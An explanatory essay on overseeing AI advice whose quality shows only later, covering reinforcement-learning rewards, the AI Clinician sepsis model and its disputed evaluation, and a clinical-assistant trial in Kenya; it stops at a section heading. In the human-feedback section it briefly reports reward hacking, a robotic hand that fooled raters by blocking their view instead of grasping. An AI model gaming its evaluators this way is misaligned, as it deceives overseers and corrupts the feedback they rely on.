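# Overseeing AI advice whose quality only shows later

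## Judging advice before its consequences are known

AI systems give a lot of advice that nobody can check until months or decades later, if ever, such as which treatment to use, which investment to make or which line of research to pursue. People have to judge this advice before then. A doctor decides whether to act on a recommended treatment, and the company training the model decides whether to reward the recommendation. An overseer is a person, group or other model whose judgment is used to train the AI or to decide whether to use its output.

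In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) asked how to train an office-cleaning robot when its designers care about how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Such an inspection would take too long to repeat for every training example, so the designers rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight, and researchers now use the term for methods meant to let overseers judge work that they could not judge well unaided. A patient enough inspector could find out how clean the office is, but much advice cannot be checked this way because the outcomes that would show its quality have not happened yet.

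Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system, or agent, finds itself in some situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which counts later rewards as well as the next one. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define the return as a discounted sum:

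G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The agent is "myopic" when γ is 0, pursuing only the next reward, and becomes farsighted as γ approaches 1. The horizon is the time or number of steps between an action and the last consequence that counts. Even a mild discount shortens it sharply. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, a reward one year away counts for less than 3 percent of its full value.

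Immediate reward can be misleading even in a very simple environment. Sutton and Barto describe a small grid in which an agent gets 10 points for leaving one square and 5 for leaving another. For an agent that moves at random, the first square is worth only 8.8 points, because leaving it puts the agent near the edge of the grid, where it loses points by bumping into the wall. The second is worth slightly more than 5, because leaving it puts the agent in a better position.

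Outcome supervision means rewarding or judging an AI by the final result of its actions. A chess program that gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else learns this way. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding it for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Process supervision means rewarding or judging the individual steps. A chess move can be scored by how often it has led to a win or by whether an overseer, such as a grandmaster, endorses it. These scores can differ, since a move that every grandmaster dislikes may still win most of its games.

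The timing of the judgment also matters. In foresight evaluation, the judge rates advice by predicting its consequences before anyone knows them. In hindsight evaluation, the judge sees the consequences, real or simulated, before rating the advice. The standard method of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, mostly relies on foresight. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks the method into three steps: people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. People who rate an answer about back surgery, for example, usually don't find out how the surgery went for any patient.

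### One decision about back surgery

Suppose a woman with a slipped disc asks an AI system whether to have an operation. It recommends the operation, and she goes ahead. Was that good advice?

Advice about surgery is hard to judge early, because a patient's leg may hurt for weeks after a successful operation and a failure may take years to show. Trainers who wait ten years for the outcome will be evaluating a model that nobody uses any more. The usual remedy is a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the later outcome, such as the patient's pain score at six weeks. Amodei and colleagues propose letting an agent see its true reward on a small fraction of occasions, so that it can learn which easily observed signs predict that reward, and under what conditions. This helps when the true reward is hard to measure, but much less when it can't be measured until years after the advice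 is given.

Even if the outcome were known overnight, it would be a single result that followed dozens of decisions. A radiologist read the scan, a surgeon chose a technique, the patient did her exercises or skipped them, and the AI may have answered forty questions about painkillers and when to go back to work. Working out which decisions deserve praise or blame is called credit assignment. Reinforcement learning approaches it with value functions, which estimate the return to expect from each situation. If the patient's prospects fell sharply between one appointment and the next, whatever happened in between may be to blame. The simplest way to get these estimates is to average the returns that followed each situation over many visits to it.

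Judging advice by its outcomes takes many cases because luck affects each one. A patient can get an infection after a justified operation, or recover after an unnecessary one because back pain often eases without treatment. If surgery helps 80 percent of similar patients and physiotherapy helps 70 percent, a trial would need roughly 300 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. One patient's outcome therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the advice was good.

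When a patient has an operation, no one can see how she would have fared without it. This counterfactual outcome would be missing even if chance played no part, because she cannot both have the surgery and not have it. Patients who declined the operation are not a reliable comparison, since they may have declined because they were in less pain. Randomised trials solve that problem for group averages, but they do not show how an individual patient would have fared otherwise.

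An AI adviser can also influence how its advice is rated. If it describes an operation with great confidence, it may get a better rating at the time. Waiting for the outcome does not always correct this, because a patient whom it warned to expect a year of pain may call eleven months of pain a success. Casper and colleagues list several cases of people misjudging what they were shown. In one experiment, researchers used human ratings of flat images to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight instead of towards the object, and the viewers could not tell the difference. In another, people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. The robotic hand is a case of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Reward hacking requires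 no intention to deceive, because training will favour a misleading answer if it scores better than an honest one.

Learning by trial and error requires making errors, and some are permanent. If a patient follows advice to have back surgery, for example, the surgeon cannot put back the piece of disc that was removed. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, calls the problem of avoiding such errors safe exploration. In its example, a cleaning robot may experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper suggests exploring in simulation first, staying in situations where the agent could recover from even its worst action, and asking a human before doing anything risky. However, simulators cannot capture every complex situation, and an agent may explore too much or too fast for a human to check. For the patient, it is more cautious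 to try physiotherapy first, since she can still have the operation afterwards, but waiting is also risky if the disc is damaging a nerve.

### Putting the prediction into the reward

One response is to rely on people's predictions as little as possible. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call rating an agent's actions before their consequences are known "human prejudgement". They argue that it limits what an agent can learn, because the agent gets no credit for a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer feedback on results, such as from someone who has tasted a cake, to an expert's approval of the recipe. A health assistant would be rewarded based on resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor based on exam results. User feedback would adjust which measurements count, so that trial and error could correct a badly chosen mix.

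That programme is attractive where good measurements come quickly, but heart rate and exam results are only early proxies for a long, healthy life or for still being able to speak a language in ten years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug still needs real-world trials, which take time, but they treat this delay mainly as a possible limit on how fast AI could improve itself.

Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI on getting AI systems to try to do what people want, recommends judging advice before its consequences are known, which Silver and Sutton want to avoid. His essay *Thoughts on Reward Engineering* begins with a single decision that has very long-term effects. A designer who cares only about human happiness might still want an AI to help with basic science that will one day improve cancer treatment. In principle, an agent rewarded for human happiness could discover the value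 of this research for itself. Christiano asks the reader to imagine training an agent on a 40-year horizon, and says that even in theory no agent can learn to handle arbitrarily long delays this way.

Running a thousand trials in parallel gives a developer a thousand results instead of one, but the results still take forty years to arrive, and by then the policy they evaluate is forty years old. Discounting later outcomes more heavily makes the training tractable only by giving the cancer treatment no weight.

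Christiano concludes that the reward must depend on a forecast. The agent proposes an action, and the overseer predicts its long-term consequences, decides how good they would be, and sets the reward to match. The overseer's judgment therefore limits what the agent can learn, which is the limit Silver and Sutton complain of. If she cannot tell a promising line of cancer research from a dead end, the agent cannot learn the difference from her rewards. Christiano accepts this limit, saying it is not clear what other options there are, and looks to a separate technique, amplification, to make the overseer more competent.

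Before forecasting an action's long-term consequences and setting the reward, the overseer can let the agent carry out the action and watch the short-term consequences. Christiano points out that any data a developer could have used in training can go to the overseer instead, to help her predict the rest. In the surgery case, she might wait six weeks, look at the pain score, the wound and a new scan, and then forecast the next ten years. This is a better use of a surrogate than rewarding the AI directly for a low pain score, because an overseer who notices that the score is low because of morphine can disregard the score. But the surgery has to happen first, so this approach doesn't protect against permanent mistakes.

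Christiano also doubts that people can put reliable numbers on such forecasts. He imagines an overseer who estimates how happy Alice will be in a year if she drinks a cup of coffee and how happy she will be if she doesn't, then subtracts one from the other. The noise in the two estimates would be much larger than the coffee's effect. Asking directly which of two actions is better should be more reliable. But Alice either drinks the coffee or doesn't, so, as with the patient, the overseer can observe the early effects of at most one choice and has to guess at those of the other.

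A human forecast is probably not quite the only way to judge advice before its consequences are known. An agent can learn from records of how decisions made forty years ago turned out. But those records can't show how advice that nobody had thought of at the time would have turned out, and such advice is much of what people hope to get from a very capable AI. A machine could also do the forecasting. Silver and Sutton observe that training on human feedback replaced the value function with the judgement of human experts, and they want to bring back values estimated by machines. Over a long horizon, though, a value function is a prediction used in place of an outcome, just as the overseer's forecast is. The disagreement is therefore about who should make the prediction and how often anyone can check it.

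### The particle accelerator

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano described the drawback of relying on an overseer's foresight. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The humans in charge can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or they can refuse because they do not understand it, which would mean "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

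Signing off is outcome supervision, so it has all the same problems as the patient example. An accelerator takes years to build. If it performs poorly, the design, the contractors or the budget may be at fault, and if it works, nobody learns whether a simpler design would have worked as well. Christiano also worries about safety. He compares the approach to running a company by looking only at whether decisions produce profit, ignoring how people made them. He would prefer to reward a decision because people understand why it is good.

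Refusing a design that people don't understand may well be prudent for a single accelerator, but as a general policy it gives up the AI's advantage in the areas where it knows more than people do. Christiano expects such areas to appear early, since an AI can far outstrip humans in one domain while lagging behind them in many others. He also thinks competition would make a policy of refusal hard to keep up, because developers who accept any design that works will tend to get ahead of those who insist on following the argument for it.

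Engineers could build and test one magnet, or simulate the beam, to turn part of the inscrutable argument into a result they can see this year. Such tests catch faults that show up early and in individual parts, but not those that appear only after the whole machine has run for a decade. An overseer who cannot follow the physics has no good way of knowing which kind she is dealing with. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano suggests debate, in which a second AI attacks the proposal in front of a human judge, but he calls it an open question whether the accurate side would tend to win.

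## Sepsis treatment learned from 90-day survival

The AI Clinician is a computer model that recommends drug doses for intensive care patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The model learned from records of which patients lived and which died, and no overseer rated its choices along the way. Besides fighting the infection, doctors give sepsis patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little of either can leave the organs short of blood, and too much can also cause organ failure. Guidelines offer little help in choosing the dose for a particular patient, and doctors' practice varies widely.

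Delay matters less here than in the back surgery example. Hospitals had already recorded what happened to thousands of sepsis patients, so Komorowski and colleagues could train their model on those outcomes without waiting. The other obstacles remain. Each patient gets many doses but has only one outcome, luck affects that outcome, and the records don't show what a different dose would have done.

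### How a death counts against an earlier dose

Komorowski and colleagues used data from 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital, training the model on four fifths of them and keeping the rest to check the results. For each patient they took up to 72 hours of records from around the time sepsis began and divided them into four-hour steps. An algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups, or states, using 48 variables such as age, heart rate and blood test results. In each state the model could choose among five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor, 25 combinations in all.

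The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. It was given at the end of the patient's record, and every earlier step had a reward of zero. A dose that brought blood pressure back to normal therefore got no credit unless it also made survival more likely.

To find out which doses did that, Komorowski and colleagues counted how often patients in each state who got each dose moved to each other state over the next four hours. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the model could recommend only doses that doctors had chosen fairly often. The counts give the value of a dose:

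Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the patient's current state, a is the dose, and the sum runs over every state s′ that could come next. T is the probability of moving to s′, R is the reward for arriving there, and V is the value of s′ if the patient gets the policy's doses from then on. The discount factor γ was 0.99.

Suppose patients in state B, near the end of their records, have a 90 percent chance of survival, and patients in state C have a 60 percent chance. State B is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 points, and by the same calculation state C is worth 20. Four hours earlier, a patient is in state A. A small dose of vasopressor leads to B 70 percent of the time and to C 30 percent of the time, so its value is 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), or about 61. Giving no vasopressor leads to B only 40 percent of the time and is worth about 44. The small dose gets more credit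 although nobody died or recovered during those four hours. Repeating the calculation passes credit to each earlier dose, back to the start of the record.

The model used policy iteration. It began with a random policy and calculated these values, then switched to the best dose in every state and recalculated them, repeating these two steps until the best doses stopped changing.

The calculation needs a lot of data. With 750 states and 25 doses, it has to estimate 18,750 values. The training records contain roughly 200,000 steps, or about ten for each value, and the steps are spread unevenly because doctors rarely use some doses. The calculation also assumes that a patient's state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Two patients in the same state therefore get the same recommendation, even if one has been improving all day and the other has been getting worse.

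Measuring survival at 90 days also adds noise. The model's data cover at most the 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, but a patient may die in the tenth week from a second infection, and that death counts against the doses given in those hours as much as a death on day four would.

### Grading the policy on other doctors' decisions

Komorowski and colleagues then needed to know whether their policy was better than what doctors already did. Trying it on patients could have killed some of them. They could have simulated patients using the table of transitions from which the policy had learned, but the simulation would have repeated any mistakes in the table. So they used records of patients whom doctors had treated in their own way to estimate how the policy would have performed, a method called off-policy evaluation.

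The method they used, weighted importance sampling, pays most attention to patients who happened to get the treatment that the new policy would have given. Each patient i gets a weight, and the estimate is a weighted average of the patients' returns:

wᵢ = Π p(a | s) / q(a | s)

V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In the first line, a is the dose the patient got at some step, p is the probability that the new policy would have given it in that state, and q is the probability that a doctor would have. The symbol Π means multiplying the ratios for all the patient's steps. In the second line, G is the patient's return, which here depends on survival. If doctors give a certain dose a quarter of the time and the new policy always gives it, a patient who got that dose counts four times, also representing three similar patients who got a different dose.

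If the policy always gave its preferred dose, a single step at which the doctors gave a different one would reduce the patient's weight to zero. Komorowski and colleagues therefore had the policy give its preferred dose 99 percent of the time and spread the other 1 percent over the remaining doses. Even so, if doctors choose each of two doses a quarter of the time, a step at which the patient got the policy's preferred dose multiplies the weight by about 4, and a step at which the patient got the other one divides it by 600. An average record has about 14 steps. If the policy and the doctors agreed at random on half of all steps, only one patient in 16,384 would have agreement on all 14, and the set kept for checking had 3,417 admissions.

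This can go badly wrong. Suppose 60 out of 100 patients have mild cases. Doctors leave some of them untreated, and 5 percent die with or without treatment. The other 40 have severe cases. Doctors treat all of them, and 40 percent die. The overall death rate is 19 percent, with 3 deaths among the mild cases and 16 among the severe ones.

When scored with importance sampling, a policy of never treating anyone appears to cut deaths from 19 percent to 5 percent. All 40 severe patients received treatment, which this policy would never give, so they have a weight of zero. Only the untreated mild cases remain, and 5 percent of them died.

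The records don't show how the severe patients would have fared without treatment. If all 40 had died, the policy's true death rate would be 43 percent. Collecting more records wouldn't help, because doctors would have treated the severe patients in those too. Importance sampling can be trusted only where doctors sometimes made the choice the new policy would make. Even then, they may have had reasons that aren't in the records. If a doctor gives extra vasopressor because a patient looks grey, and nobody records this, the extra dose will look more harmful than it is.

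Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the model, each grouping patients into states differently, and kept the one with the best cautious estimate, the lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome because 90-day survival was not available. The estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI's. Ignoring the discount, these values correspond to death rates of about 22 percent and 8 percent. The conversion is rough, since 16.4 percent of these patients actually died in hospital.

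Death rates were also lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI's recommendations, and rose as the gap widened. This is weaker evidence for the AI's advice than it seems, because a doctor who gives far more vasopressor than the model suggests may be treating a patient who is already dying.

### The dispute over the sickest patients

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs at all, which Komorowski and colleagues had scored for comparison, did better than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. Jeter and colleagues argued that the scoring flaw behind this odd result also inflated the AI's score, because the AI "does not get graded on the tough cases". When a patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but the patient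 nearly drops out of the AI's score if the AI would have chosen differently.

They also tried to recreate the model, using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. They published the record of one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version of the model recommended no treatment.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues agreed that importance sampling scores the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, but denied that this explained the AI's score. If it did, they argued, the AI would mostly recommend doing nothing, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. In the hospitals used for testing, doctors gave vasopressors 17 percent of the time, and the AI would have given them 30 percent of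 the time.

This is a good answer to the suggestion that the model had learned to leave patients alone. But it doesn't show that the score was fair, because importance sampling can discard the sickest patients whenever a policy treats them differently from their doctors, including when it treats them more aggressively.

The reply also objected to the re-creation, and the objection was partly fair. Jeter and colleagues had used a much sicker group of patients, 40 percent of whom died, and one-hour time steps instead of four-hour ones. A single patient's record from a different model is poor evidence about the original model. That patient's doctors had also allowed very low blood pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests that the case was unusual.

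Komorowski and colleagues reported two further checks. When they simulated 2.5 million patients treated in the doctors' usual way, the model predicted that 22.47 percent would die, against 22.5 percent in the data. This shows that the table of transitions describes ordinary care well on average, but not that it correctly predicts what happens under the AI's doses. They also found that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the AI's preferred dose more than 5 percent of the time. That rules out most recommendations far outside usual practice, but in the other states, nearly a third of the total, at most one decision in twenty provides direct evidence about the recommended dose.

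Jeter and colleagues also criticised the four-hour steps. Vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on the drug within one step. The average for those four hours may look normal, and the model could learn that patients with normal blood pressure need vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

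Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested this by training policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays. They scored each policy by estimated survival, which was 94.1 percent for the doctors. With the more stable of their two training methods, the one-hour and two-hour policies did best overall, but the differences were small. When they scored all the policies on data divided into four-hour steps, for instance, the estimates ranged from 94.4 to 94.9 percent. The other training method showed no consistent advantage for shorter steps.

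Shorter steps also make the policy harder to grade, because they give it more chances to disagree with the doctors. Sun and Tang measured this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of patients who still count after weighting. Their test set had about 2,750 stays. For policies from the more stable method, the effective sample was over 300 with eight-hour steps and no more than 50 with one-hour steps. One policy appeared to raise survival to 97.6 percent, but its effective sample was about 26 patients. Across the candidate policies, estimated survival came close to 100 percent when the effective sample was small and fell as it grew. Anyone who picks the policy with the highest estimated survival is therefore likely to pick one whose estimate rests on very few patients.

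### Blood pressure or survival

Jeter and colleagues thought the reward was part of the problem. Fluids and vasopressors treat low blood pressure over hours and do not cure the infection. They argued that Komorowski and colleagues, by rewarding survival alone, had kept the model from learning the basic connection between the drugs and blood pressure. They wanted the reward to include short-term goals, such as adequate blood pressure and urine output, as well as survival.

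Komorowski and colleagues replied that survival is what matters to patients and that nobody knows the ideal blood pressure in sepsis. Randomised trials had found no difference in death rates between blood pressure targets. They added that doctors often give too much fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, that the excess later harms the patient's organs, and that experienced doctors warn their juniors against "making the numbers look good".

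One of their examples was a trial by the ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, published in 2000. Patients on ventilators for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, got either the large breaths that were then common or breaths about half that size. For the first few days, patients on large breaths had better oxygen levels. A doctor watching the monitor, or an AI rewarded for oxygenation, would have preferred the large breaths. But about 40 percent of the patients who got them died, compared with 31 percent of those on small breaths. Large breaths hold open more of the lung, which lets in more oxygen, but they also overstretch and injure it.

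A surrogate is reliable for choosing between treatments when the treatment affects survival only through the surrogate. Oxygen did not meet this condition, because breath size also affected survival by injuring the lungs, and oxygen readings in the first few days did not reflect that damage. Oxygen still matters to survival, and among patients treated the same way, those with better oxygen levels may well live longer, but that isn't enough to make it a good surrogate for choosing between treatments.

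The trial supports Komorowski and colleagues' caution about surrogates, but survival is still hard to learn from. The ARDS Network could use survival because it assigned patients to treatments at random, compared only two treatments and enrolled 861 patients. The AI Clinician had to estimate thousands of values from patients whose doctors had chosen their doses rather than assigning them at random. Short-term measures are attractive because less happens between the dose and the measurement to obscure the dose's effect.

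### Adding judgment to the reward

Some of the AI Clinician's creators later added short-term penalties to the reward. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and earlier research to define four dangerous decisions. One was giving little or no treatment to a patient with low blood pressure, and another was giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Doctors made one of the four decisions in about 2.2 percent of the recorded steps. The original AI Clinician did so 6 percent less often than the doctors. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision, and the retrained model made 12 percent fewer of them than the doctors.

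These penalties are a mild form of process supervision. Experts need to recognise only a few mistakes in advance, and survival still determines the rest of the policy. But some of the decisions treated as mistakes may have been sensible. When blood pressure was very low, doctors gave little or no treatment more than half the time, often when the patient was otherwise fairly well.

Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy. The original AI scored 99.5, the safer version 90 and the doctors 0. If the scale still ran from −100 to +100, those scores would mean that almost nobody dies under the original AI and that half of the doctors' patients die. Neither is believable, so the estimates are little help in judging whether the extra safety led to more deaths.

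Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, removed survival from the reward altogether. They argued that survival depends so much on luck and on how sick the patient was that a model trained on deaths alone would learn false links between treatment and survival. They trained policies on 7,501 sepsis patients using several different rewards. One counted only survival to discharge from intensive care. Another followed the SOFA score, which grades how badly a patient's organs are failing, and so gave feedback at every step. Their own system, medR, had a language model write a reward function that gave credit for improvements in the patient's condition and penalized heavy doses.

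For their main measure, Xu and colleagues scored every policy with a reward function written by a different language model. The function did not count deaths, and higher scores are better. The doctors scored −54.5, and the policy trained on survival did little better, at −45.3. The policy trained on SOFA scored −13.1 and the best version of medR scored −12.4, which is too close to separate them with confidence. These results show that training on survival worked poorly for whatever this function rewards, but they can't show that patients would live longer under the SOFA or medR policies. In a separate test on kidney dialysis, the policy trained on survival scored −35.0, about the same as the best version of medR at −34.7.

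Xu and colleagues made better use of survival by testing the rewards themselves. The language model wrote many candidate rewards, and the researchers checked whether patients who earned more under each one had tended to survive with stable SOFA scores. For sepsis, the correlation for medR was 0.68. This is much easier to do with the available data than training, because a single correlation draws on thousands of patients, which averages out much of the luck, and doesn't require working out which dose saved which patient. The surrogate problem remains, though. Oxygen levels might well have passed the test, since patients with more oxygen in their blood tend to do better, and an AI rewarded for oxygen would still have chosen the large breaths.

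They also gave a language model each patient's full record, including whether the patient survived, and asked it to divide the credit or blame among the doctor's decisions. A policy trained on these judgments scored −17.9, much better than the one trained on survival alone. But like people who evaluate decisions in hindsight, the language model tended to credit decisions throughout the records of survivors and blame decisions throughout the records of patients who died.

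Researchers also disagree about how long to track survival. Xu and colleagues counted deaths only up to discharge from intensive care, because a death 60 days later could train the model to treat stabilising and discharging the patient as a mistake. Komorowski and colleagues chose 90 days because patients care about surviving beyond their hospital stay. Stopping at discharge removes noise from later events that the doses could not have influenced, but it also misses any harm from the doses that appears only after discharge.

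Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, avoid relying on a single surrogate. MedGym is a set of simulated patients, built from the same hospital database as the AI Clinician, on which researchers can test treatment policies without risk. Its sepsis reward follows a version of the SOFA organ score and subtracts points for vasopressor use. As a separate safety measure, Wang and colleagues track lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. If lactate rises while a policy improves the organ score, researchers have a warning that the reward is missing something. The warning's reliability depends on how well the simulation predicts patients' responses to doses that doctors may seldom have given.

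### What doctors do with the advice

All of these estimates assume that patients receive the doses the policy recommends, but in practice a doctor would see the recommendation and then decide. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians use the AI Clinician's recommendations on real patients' records. Some ignored the advice throughout, and others relied on it in every decision. A third group accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The rest adapted the recommendations, for example by following one part and adjusting or delaying another. The estimates score the policy alone, so they don't show how patients would fare when clinicians follow only some of its advice.

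Sivaraman and several of the same researchers later measured whether advice from a newer model improved decisions (*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin et al., 2026). The model ranks treatments by the predicted risk of death in hospital. The researchers first used importance sampling on 6,928 patients to compare the model's recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The recommendations scored better overall, but the advantage disappeared among the patients doctors are most likely to want help with, those with abnormal readings in several organ systems and those for whom the reasonable treatments varied widely.

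The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex cases each. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Without AI advice, the physicians chose a treatment that the panel considered optimal 47.1 percent of the time. With a single recommendation from the model, they did so 56.3 percent of the time, although the difference could have been due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8 percent of the time.

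So mediocre advice may have helped, or at least did no measurable harm overall. Physicians who saw the model's recommendation picked that exact treatment more often than unaided physicians did, and there was no clear sign that they did this less when the advice was poor. But many who saw poor advice chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same fluids with a little more vasopressor, and these choices were optimal much more often than choices further from the recommendation. A few physicians wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the case.

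Physicians who instead saw a list of treatments to avoid chose optimal treatments 42.9 percent of the time, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation. The researchers had hoped the list would encourage independent thinking.

The panel in this experiment rated treatments without seeing their outcomes, so any good treatment the model found that experts undervalue would have counted as an error. The experiment therefore can't show whether advice learned from survival helps more patients survive. Showing that would take a randomised trial, such as the one that tested a clinical assistant in Kenya.

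The AI Clinician's developers planned to work up to such a trial. They first showed its recommendations to off-duty doctors using batches of real patients' data, so the recommendations could not affect anyone's care. The next step was Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, a study that would run the system in real time at the bedside in four London intensive care units. It would have 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients, and would test whether this use was feasible before a larger trial measured whether patients did better. Imperial last updated a registry entry for the study in February 2023, when it expected the study to finish that June. No results from the bedside study appear to have been published, and it is still unknown whether the AI Clinician's advice would save lives.

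## A clinical assistant in Kenya: expert ratings and patient outcomes

AI Consult checks clinicians' work during appointments at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Unlike the AI Clinician, it has been tested in a large randomised trial. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports what experts and patients thought of the care and whether the patients got better.

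Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. As the officer types up the visit, the record system sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model checks them for mistakes and gaps and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore, and red shows a warning about a critical problem. Officers make every final decision and can copy the model's suggestions into the record.

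Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned officers rather than patients, because an officer who learned something from the tool with one patient might apply it to the next. Of the 103 officers, 52 had the tool and 51 used the same record system without it. Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients at 16 clinics. The main analysis covers 9,347 of these patients. It excludes those the researchers could not reach afterwards and those who saw more than one officer.

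Six Kenyan family physicians read the records of 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan, without knowing which officers had the tool. This was foresight evaluation, since the records did not show how the patients fared. Another 826 patients answered questions about their satisfaction on the day of the visit. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days later to ask what had happened. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription or death. The physicians decided which reported events counted as treatment failure, so this outcome also depended on expert judgment, though in hindsight.

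| Measure | Who judged it | Patients | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis | Physicians reading records | 2,000 | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan | Physicians reading records | 2,000 | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| High satisfaction | Patients, on the day | 826 | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | Physicians, after follow-up calls | 9,347 | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
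| Hospital admission or death within 14 days | Physicians, after follow-up calls | 9,347 | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. A ratio above 1 favours the tool for ratings and satisfaction, while a ratio below 1 favours it for failures, admissions and deaths. The experts clearly preferred the care given with the tool. If half of the treatment plans written without it earned at least a certain rating, an odds ratio of 1.71 means that about 63 percent of those written with it would. Patients, who never saw the tool, were equally satisfied either way. The effect on treatment failure is uncertain, and even its direction depends on how one counts failures.

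### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2 percent) and for 94 of the 4,654 others (2.0 percent). The raw odds of failure were slightly higher with the tool (odds ratio about 1.08), but the adjusted odds were lower (odds ratio 0.77). The University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, reported the raw percentages in its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. NPR reported the adjusted figure, a 23 percent decrease in failures, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

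Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal, but the most likely cause is that the two groups of officers were spread differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure regardless of who treated them, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

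Suppose the tool prevents a quarter of failures at each of two clinics, cutting the failure rate from 4 percent to 3 percent at clinic A and from 2 percent to 1.5 percent at clinic B. Officers with the tool see 3,000 patients at A and 1,000 at B, so they have 90 + 15 = 105 failures. Officers without it see 1,000 patients at A and 3,000 at B, so they have 40 + 60 = 100. The officers with the tool have more failures even though it lowers the failure rate at both clinics.

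The adjusted analysis deals with this by allowing each clinic and each officer a different underlying failure rate. That makes it the better guide, but its interval runs from a 45 percent reduction in the odds of failure to an 8 percent increase. An interval around the raw odds ratio, even ignoring the differences between officers, would run from about a 19 percent reduction to a 43 percent increase. Both intervals are consistent with no effect. The raw gap is only eight patients, and the researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other, so a few unreported failures could change that gap.

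The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulled each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which favoured the tool.

### The earlier study of 39,849 visits

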